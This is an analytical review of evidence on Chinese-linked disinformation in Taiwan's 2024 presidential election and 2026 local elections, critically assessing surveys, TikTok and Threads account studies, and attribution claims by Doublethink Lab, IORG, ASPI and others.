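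邱 and colleagues, who cite the Lab's full findings, add that the videos came from influencers who usually posted about clothes or makeup. The influencers claimed that there had been fraud in 2020 and that it would happen again.

The shared script is good evidence of coordination, but not of who ordered the videos. Niven describes one way Beijing might influence apolitical creators. In research on WeChat, the Lab found that Taiwanese creators who wanted to sell products in China were advised to make 10 percent of their posts support unification, because the algorithm would favor them. This could explain why a beauty influencer would post about politics, but the advice concerned a different app and a different message.

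Niven writes that after the vote, a campaign claiming fraud "gained significant traction" among TPP voters, so the Lab's pre-election finding that most of them trusted the electoral process was probably out of date. This is plausible, since Klepper and Wu (2024) also describe Ko's supporters sharing the videos widely on TikTok in *How Taiwan preserved election integrity by fighting back against disinformation*, an Associated Press report. But Niven cites no post-election poll and does not say who ran the campaign.

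### The case for PRC involvement

邱 and colleagues see traces of Chinese involvement in the fraud rumors. They cite the scripted TikTok videos and the Lab's research on 兩岸頭條 ("Cross-Strait Headlines"), a page that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau had earlier linked to money from a mainland company. The funding is evidence of a tie to the mainland, but it doesn't show that the page produced any of the clips.

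Radio Free Asia found that rumors that began in Taiwan had spread to Weibo, where Chinese media and influencers used them to persuade a mainland audience that Taiwan's results were unreliable. The dispute over Indian workers followed the same sequence. The Taipei Times editorial makes a much stronger claim, calling Alisasa's videos a "classic example" of Chinese cognitive warfare. Its only evidence is that the clips had appeared on Chinese-owned apps, where anybody could have uploaded footage from Taiwan.

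Li thinks it is hard to identify who created the false claims. People inside the counting stations seem to have filmed many of the clips, and the comments used colloquial Taiwanese language. Klepper and Wu also say the source of the videos is unclear. However, local language does not prove that the author is local. Klepper and Wu mention a video the Lab had found on a Chinese-run Facebook page, in which a man with a Taiwanese accent spread a story about a DPP legislator's supposed affair.

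The best evidence of a link between TikTok and Douyin comes from IORG, not the Lab, and concerns a boat accident rather than vote fraud. In February 2024, a month after the election, a Chinese speedboat capsized near the Taiwanese island of Kinmen. The most-viewed TikTok video about it came from an anonymous account called Two Tea Eggs. IORG used speech analysis to compare the account's videos with those of PRC state media on Douyin, and found 106 pairs with identical footage, involving five state media accounts. IORG also considered when the videos were posted, because an ordinary user might copy a clip or two, but frequent matches within a short time suggest that the accounts share material or work together.

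Matching footage alone cannot show who controls an account. A sympathizer could download state media videos and repost them quickly, or both accounts could take footage from a third source. Taiwan News reports that the Kinmen video first appeared on YouTube. But an account that regularly posts footage before state media do can't simply be copying them. IORG calls Two Tea Eggs "likely" a proxy for PRC state media and says it has not identified the controlling body. Taiwan News, in its account of an IORG presentation, attributes the campaign more firmly to CCP operatives in Fujian. The finding makes it more believable that Beijing could have spread fraud clips through TikTok, but it does not trace any of those clips to Beijing.

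### TikTok users and their opinions

GMF describes an IORG poll in which more than half of TikTok users agreed that the Tsai government's pro-US position had provoked Beijing, compared with 38% of non-users. RBC-Ukraine's *China's TikTok users prone to support pro-Beijing narratives*, which relays a Newsweek article on an IORG poll, reports that 18.2% of respondents were active users of Chinese-language TikTok.

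TikTok could have caused the gap by changing people's minds, but self-selection could also explain it. More than 60% of Taiwanese TikTok users are between 18 and 39, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, and the TPP was especially popular with young voters. If TPP voters are more likely both to use TikTok and to blame the DPP for tension with China, users will differ from non-users even if the app has no effect. People who already enjoy mainland entertainment or distrust the United States may also be more likely to install it.

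Comparing users and non-users of the same age and party would remove some of this problem. A better test would follow the same people before and after they started using the app. The Lab's March 2025 survey, which Taiwan News covered, compared active users with people who spent much less time on TikTok, and again found the active users closer to Beijing's narratives. It also reported answers by party. But people choose how much they use TikTok, so it is still unclear whether the app caused the difference.

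### The YouTube study

In *Understanding Voter Fraud Misinformation Videos during the 2024 Taiwan Election on YouTube*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) of Renmin University in Beijing examined how Taiwanese YouTube channels handled the fraud claims. They collected 5,641 videos that 94 media and political accounts posted between 12 January and 1 February 2024. A language model identified 2,771 that concerned ballots. The researchers reviewed these themselves and found 170 that discussed fraud.

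Channels aligned with the DPP posted 88 of the 170, TPP channels 44, KMT channels 24 and the rest 14. The DPP channels mainly rebutted the claims, while support for the claims came mostly from TPP and KMT channels.

Videos about the fraud claims had a median of about 12,600 views and 76 comments, compared with 24,300 views and 42 comments for other videos from the same accounts. Median likes were nearly equal, at 413 and 402, although the abstract wrongly lists fewer likes among the findings. Li and colleagues conclude that the topic had limited reach but provoked intense discussion. However, their comparison combines videos that promoted the claims with videos that refuted them, so it can't show which kind drew the comments. They also collected the data in late August 2024, by which time some videos may have disappeared.

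The study's evidence that the TPP and KMT may have coordinated is weak. It is that KMT-aligned television channels picked up scenes that TPP channels had posted first, which also happens when journalists cover a viral story. The study received PRC state funding and considers only coordination between Taiwanese parties, so it does little to help judge Beijing's role.

### Officials and the losing candidates

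The Central Election Commission held a news conference to answer the claims, and on 15 January it explained one of the Taoyuan clips on its social media page. By 17 January, election authorities had referred 25 possible cases of fraud to the judiciary, according to Radio Free Asia. The commission also had a direct channel for reporting videos to TikTok. TikTok says in *2024 大選* (2024) that this channel led it to remove 82 videos before users shared them, though the channel covered any suspected breach of election law or TikTok's rules, not only fraud claims.

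Hou and Ko both conceded on election night, but on 16 January Ko claimed on Facebook that his party had videos of ballot-box tampering and vote theft. He backed away from the claim the following day, and the Taipei Times quotes him as saying "it is impossible to conduct large-scale rigging in Taiwan." The FactCheck Center overlooked Ko's Facebook claim when it later wrote that no candidate had questioned the result or suspected fraud.

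On 24 January, TPP legislators showed some of the debunked clips again at a public event, this time to demand that staff follow the counting rules more closely. The request was reasonable after the breach in Nantou, but showing the clips gave misleading videos another audience.

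## Voter surveys and outside assessments of scale and effect

In the last days of the campaign, Doublethink Lab also asked a national sample about many of the stories it had been tracking, to find out how many voters believed them. The survey is the most direct evidence of what people thought just before the vote, but it is much harder to establish where they got those beliefs.

### The Lab's survey

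According to Doublethink Lab's data tables, the polling company DSIGroup interviewed 1,504 people aged 20 and over by telephone between 1 and 10 January 2024, 1,053 on landlines and 451 on mobile phones. It weighted the answers to correct for groups that were hard to reach. For example, it counted the 50 landline respondents in their twenties as 159.

Niven places the poll before the election, yet he writes that the Lab asked people who they "voted for" and whether they had changed their vote. The questionnaire explains most of this discrepancy, since interviewers asked which candidate people intended to vote for and whether any issue over the past year had changed their original party preference or voting intention. The voters who "switched" therefore probably planned to switch.

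Niven could also have used an exit poll of 840 voters in the city of Taoyuan, who reported how they had voted. The poll is in *2024 Taiwan Election*, a data sheet that does not name the Lab but repeats most of its questions. But Niven calls his poll representative, and the Taoyuan poll was not. About 44% of its sample had voted for Ko, far above his national share, and about 60% were under 40.

Niven's claim that KMT and TPP voters assign "majority blame" for tension with China to the DPP also barely fits the Taoyuan numbers. If he means more than half of each group, at least 264 of these voters in Taoyuan must have blamed the DPP. Only 264 people in the whole sample did, which would mean that no DPP voter or abstainer was among them. The national survey fits more easily, so it is very likely the source of his results by party. He does not identify his data, however, and may still have taken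 the finding about switching from the exit poll.

The national sample did not perfectly match the electorate either. Among respondents who named one of the three candidates, 43% chose Lai, 25% Hou and 31% Ko. Hou's share of the actual vote was eight points higher, and Ko's was almost five points lower. Some of the gap may be due to people changing their minds in the last days, or to the 15% of the sample who would not say or did not know. But if the survey reached too few KMT voters, its national totals probably understate how many people believed the narratives, since KMT voters believed them most.

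### What voters believed

Interviewers introduced each statement with "Some people say" and offered three degrees of agreement and three of disagreement. The table combines these and leaves out people who gave no answer.

| Statement, paraphrased | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The DPP has a severe problem with corruption and pork-barrel politics | 56% | 36% |
| The government favors certain companies and supplies poor vaccines and contaminated eggs | 52% | 43% |
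| The United States is untrustworthy and only wants to exploit Taiwan | 48% | 44% |
| The government is Taiwan's main producer of misinformation | 43% | 51% |
| The United States would definitely not send military help if the PRC attacked | 41% | 51% |
| The United States uses Taiwan to provoke China and push Taiwan into war | 38% | 55% |
| The DPP's defense policy makes young people a "sacrificial lamb" | 34% | 62% |
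| The DPP is no different from the CCP, and Taiwan lacks free speech | 31% | 65% |

Belief in the claims differed widely by party. Niven reports that a clear majority of KMT voters and a slimmer majority of TPP voters accepted the three statements about the United States as a set. Clear majorities of both parties' supporters also believed the claims about vaccines and eggs, the claim that the government is the main source of misinformation, and the claim that the DPP is no different from the CCP. The national figure for that last claim is so low that few DPP voters can have agreed with it.

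Only about 290 respondents intended to vote for Hou and 357 for Ko, so results for either group have a margin of error of at least five points, and a "slim majority" of TPP voters might not be a majority.

The wording probably raised agreement too. Every statement in the table criticizes the government or the United States, and some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out. Several statements also combine separate claims, so someone who was angry about eggs but had no doubts about vaccines had to give a single answer to both.

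A later poll suggests that the Lab did not greatly exaggerate doubts about American help. In a telephone survey of 1,236 adults in late May 2024, reported by the Taipei Times, 59.6% expected the United States to intervene militarily in a conflict. In the Lab's survey, 51% disagreed that the United States would definitely not send help. The questions differed and the election took place between the two surveys, but in both, more than half expected some American support.

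When the Lab asked who was mainly responsible for misinformation during the election, 27% of respondents named the DPP and 15% named the PRC or CCP. In *Truth Matters*, a 2024 survey by the Taiwan FactCheck Center, 71.75% said foreign actors create misinformation frequently or occasionally. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the Center asked about each kind of actor separately, while the Lab asked for one main culprit. Someone who thought China spread false information could still have named the DPP in the Lab's survey if they thought it spread more, and 40% of the Lab's respondents did not name anyone.

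### Trust in elections and the vaccine theory

Two-thirds of the Lab's respondents trusted the electoral system and 28% distrusted it. Among KMT voters, 57% distrusted it, while 66% of TPP voters trusted it. The interviews ended three days before the vote, so the videos of supposed fraud that spread on election night cannot explain the KMT figure. The Taoyuan exit poll, in which 68% trusted the system, also came before most of those videos. Neither poll measured how far trust fell among Ko's supporters afterward.

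Niven says the "clear number-one issue" for voters leaving the DPP for the KMT or TPP was a conspiracy theory that DPP corruption had delivered dangerous, locally made vaccines to citizens. He cites this as a tangible effect of information manipulation on voting. But the finding depends on a small part of the national survey's sample. Voters leaving the DPP were only some of the 398 people who named an issue that had changed their preference, and Niven does not say how many. People also don't always know why they changed their minds, and someone already unhappy with the government could pick vaccines as the reason afterward.

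Niven adds that belief in the vaccine narrative had the largest negative correlation with satisfaction with Taiwan's democracy, at −0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1. People who agreed more strongly with the narrative tended to be less satisfied, and the relationship is strong for two opinion questions.

This does not mean that the theory caused 38% of the dissatisfaction. Losing faith in the system could instead have made people more willing to believe that officials would sell them bad vaccines. Dislike of the governing party, the DPP, could also explain both answers. Nearly half of the respondents disliked the party, which would make them more likely to believe the accusation and less likely to approve of how democracy was working under its rule. Comparing people who disliked the DPP equally would show how much of the correlation remains.

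It is also unclear what the −0.62 measures. The only statement about vaccines in the national questionnaire also mentions eggs and favored companies. If Niven used that statement, the coefficient reflects a general suspicion of government corruption as much as a belief about vaccines. Either way, the correlation can't show whether anyone had seen PRC content.

### How much was Beijing's doing?

Niven argues that the CCP "likely bears significant responsibility" for shifting Taiwanese attitudes on security and democracy, given the scale and duration of its campaigns and its role as an amplifier. His colleagues were more cautious in January, when they admitted that manipulation is hard to tell from real opinion. Taiwan News noted that this left open how much influence the campaigns had.

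The survey supports the cautious view better. The Lab chose statements it had seen the CCP promoting, so the answers show how many people agreed with Beijing's messages, not where they had heard them. Niven's claim is also about a change in attitudes, and to show a change the Lab would need earlier answers to the same questions. To link that change to Beijing, it would also need some record of what respondents had seen.

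Respondents' news habits suggest that any direct effect was small. Asked for up to three main sources of political information, 65% named television, 29% YouTube and 24% Facebook. Only 3% named TikTok, and Weibo, WeChat and Xiaohongshu were each named by fewer than 1%. If PRC messages reached most voters, they did so mainly through Taiwanese media and American platforms. This is consistent with Niven's idea of the CCP as a "super-amplifier" of local stories, but Beijing's share of the effect would then be very hard to isolate.

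He concludes, however, that the CCP has "utterly failed" to sell its model of government, citing other polling in which fewer than 10% of Taiwanese see China as trustworthy. In his account, Beijing has been much better at damaging trust in Taipei and Washington than at building trust in itself.

### Other measures of the 2024 campaign

Government agencies and researchers outside the Lab measured the campaign in different units. By early January 2024, Taiwan's authorities had investigated almost 3,000 suspected interference attempts. That total indicates the investigators' workload, but not how many attempts turned out to be foreign or how many voters they reached.

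In the edition of its *2024 Taiwan Presidential Election Information Manipulation AI Observation Report* covering 30 December 2023 to 6 January 2024, Taiwan AI Labs attributed 41,733 of 2,232,393 community items (1.87%) to 3,495 troll accounts, or about 12 items per account. It also classed 606 of 9,357 media items (6.48%) as coming from PRC state-affiliated media.

The 1.87% figure suggests that identifiable trolls produced a small part of the online discussion, although a few posts can still matter if a television program picks them up. It doesn't measure China's share of the debate, because "troll" describes an account's behavior, not who runs it. Chinese accounts that behave like ordinary users would be missed. The 6.48% figure has a different denominator, so the two percentages can't be added.

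On 10 January the group reported that troll accounts were exploiting a mistake by the defense ministry, which had warned of a missile in the English text of its alert about a Chinese satellite launch. Focus Taiwan's *'Troll groups' use missile alert debacle to influence election* (2024) calls the group "government-backed," which is relevant when its findings favor the government. But the episode fits the Lab's observation that outside actors often seize on real disputes.

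ASPI identified at least two actors in China and judged that their impact on the election result was likely minimal. 李's summary, *【研究與動態】澳洲智庫ASPI報告揭露 台灣2024總統大選期間的中國假訊息網絡*, describes what one of them, Spamouflage, posted besides the "Secret History." Spamouflage accounts called Lai and Hsiao pets of the United States and accused them of misusing military funds and secretly agreeing to arms purchases worth NT$2 trillion. Other posts used altered pictures to accuse the foreign minister, Joseph Wu, of an affair.

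These accusations combine the Lab's themes of corruption and US skepticism, so ASPI and the Lab broadly agree on the content. They seem further apart on the effect because ASPI judged whether certain networks changed one result, while Niven wrote about attitudes over several years. Lai's victory is compatible with both positions, since a campaign can fail to stop a candidate and still make many voters more suspicious of elections.

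Outside assessments also agree with the Lab on tactics. IORG describes Chinese propaganda as becoming decentralized, which matches the shift toward unofficial voices that the Lab reported. The Thomson Foundation's *AI and disinformation in Taiwan's 2024 election* reaches compatible conclusions about fake audio and video aimed at politicians' private lives, but it relies on second-hand data from IORG, Taiwan AI Labs and the Taiwan FactCheck Center, so it adds little independent confirmation.

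### US skepticism in private messages

*US-skepticism and transnational conspiracy in the 2024 Taiwanese presidential election*, a peer-reviewed article in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, is the most detailed outside check on the Lab's work on US skepticism. The researchers started with messages that LINE users had submitted to Cofacts for checking, and used a language model to sort the misinformation into 34 topics. The largest topic the article lists, with 10,826 entries, was attacks on Taiwan's international relations, chiefly with the United States. Attacks on the DPP had 2,371 entries, and claims about ballots had 290.

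This supports the Lab's decision to treat US skepticism as a major theme. About 52% of the messages about the United States concerned what the researchers call state capacity, meaning a country's ability to do what it sets out to do. Some claimed, for instance, that Washington had printed trillions of dollars and caused inflation in Taiwan. Such messages suggest that the United States is too weak to help, whatever its intentions. The Lab's survey largely missed this view. Its statements were mostly about American motives and commitment, so a voter who thought the United States was sincere but in decline could have rejected all of them.

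The numbers depend on what LINE users found suspicious enough to submit, so a rumor that everybody believed might never have reached Cofacts. They are also counts of messages, not of believers, so they can't be compared with the Lab's percentages.

The researchers found that misinformation was most common in Facebook groups that sympathize with the KMT's camp or identify with the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. The Lab found that KMT voters were the most skeptical of Washington. These findings are consistent, which is some reason to trust both sets of data, but as with TikTok, they don't show whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

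The researchers also looked for coordination on PTT, which displays the internet address behind each post. They linked any two users who had commented under more than 200 of the same posts. One cluster stood apart, and its activity jumped at exactly 10 a.m. Comments from American addresses also peaked at the same hours as comments from Taiwan. The researchers think it likely that some users were hiding their location with a VPN, a service that routes a connection through another country. They acknowledge that the American pattern could also come from people abroad commenting when new posts appear in Taiwan. The sudden start at 10 a.m. is harder to explain that way, but it isn't enough to identify the people behind the accounts. If VPN use is common, the login addresses that outside researchers would like platforms to share will be less helpful for attribution than they seem.

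### The 2026 local elections

By the local elections of 28 November 2026, much of the attention had moved to Threads, Meta's text-based platform. The National Security Bureau, Taiwan's intelligence agency, counted over 2.5 million disputed items in nine months. SETN's *Threads在台灣太受歡迎！《華郵》：成中國認知作戰新工具*, which relays a Washington Post article, puts the total at more than two million and reports that fake accounts concentrated on the elections and on divisive issues such as energy. Disputed items are not necessarily false or Chinese in origin. The total also doesn't measure growth since the 2024 vote, even though it is nearly a thousand times the number of attempts investigated before that vote, because it counts items and the earlier figure counts cases.

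In the weeks before Taiwan's November 28, 2026 elections, officials flagged nearly 2,700 Threads accounts to Meta as suspected parts of a Chinese campaign, according to Reuters' *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), citing three officials and internal reports. The News International's *Taiwan flags 2,700 China-linked Threads accounts ahead of Nov. 28 elections* (2026) adds that officials alleged the campaign used fake personas and 2,150 AI videos, and reports that Meta removed the accounts and Beijing did not comment. The removals lend some support to the officials' complaint but don't show who ran the accounts.

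The day before the vote, SETN published an analysis by an unnamed veteran of the information industry. According to the analysis, nearly 300 Threads accounts took part in about 200 sets of coordinated reposts in a week, and more than a hundred accounts sometimes liked the same post in the same second, which rarely happens by chance. In the last two days, posts about "invisible ink" began casting doubt on the result in advance, much like the disappearing-ink rumors of 2024.

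The Lab published its own findings on 4 December. According to CNA, it described thousands of posts, most of them critical of the DPP, from suspected China-linked Threads accounts, and found that posts from 100 of the accounts had drawn more than 25 million views. That averages more than 250,000 views per account, a much larger response than the "Secret History" videos got on YouTube. But one person can view posts many times, automated accounts may add more views, and the average does not represent a typical account if a few posts drew most of the views. The 100 accounts may also overlap with the 2,700 that officials flagged.

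The Lab and the government both had reason to be careful with these accusations, because the accounts mostly attacked the DPP, which was the governing party and the party of the Lab's former chairperson. SETN reported that after the vote, the DPP's China affairs department accused foreign forces of using fake accounts, AI videos and threats against candidates. The department called on the parties to work together to trace the coordinated networks' funding.
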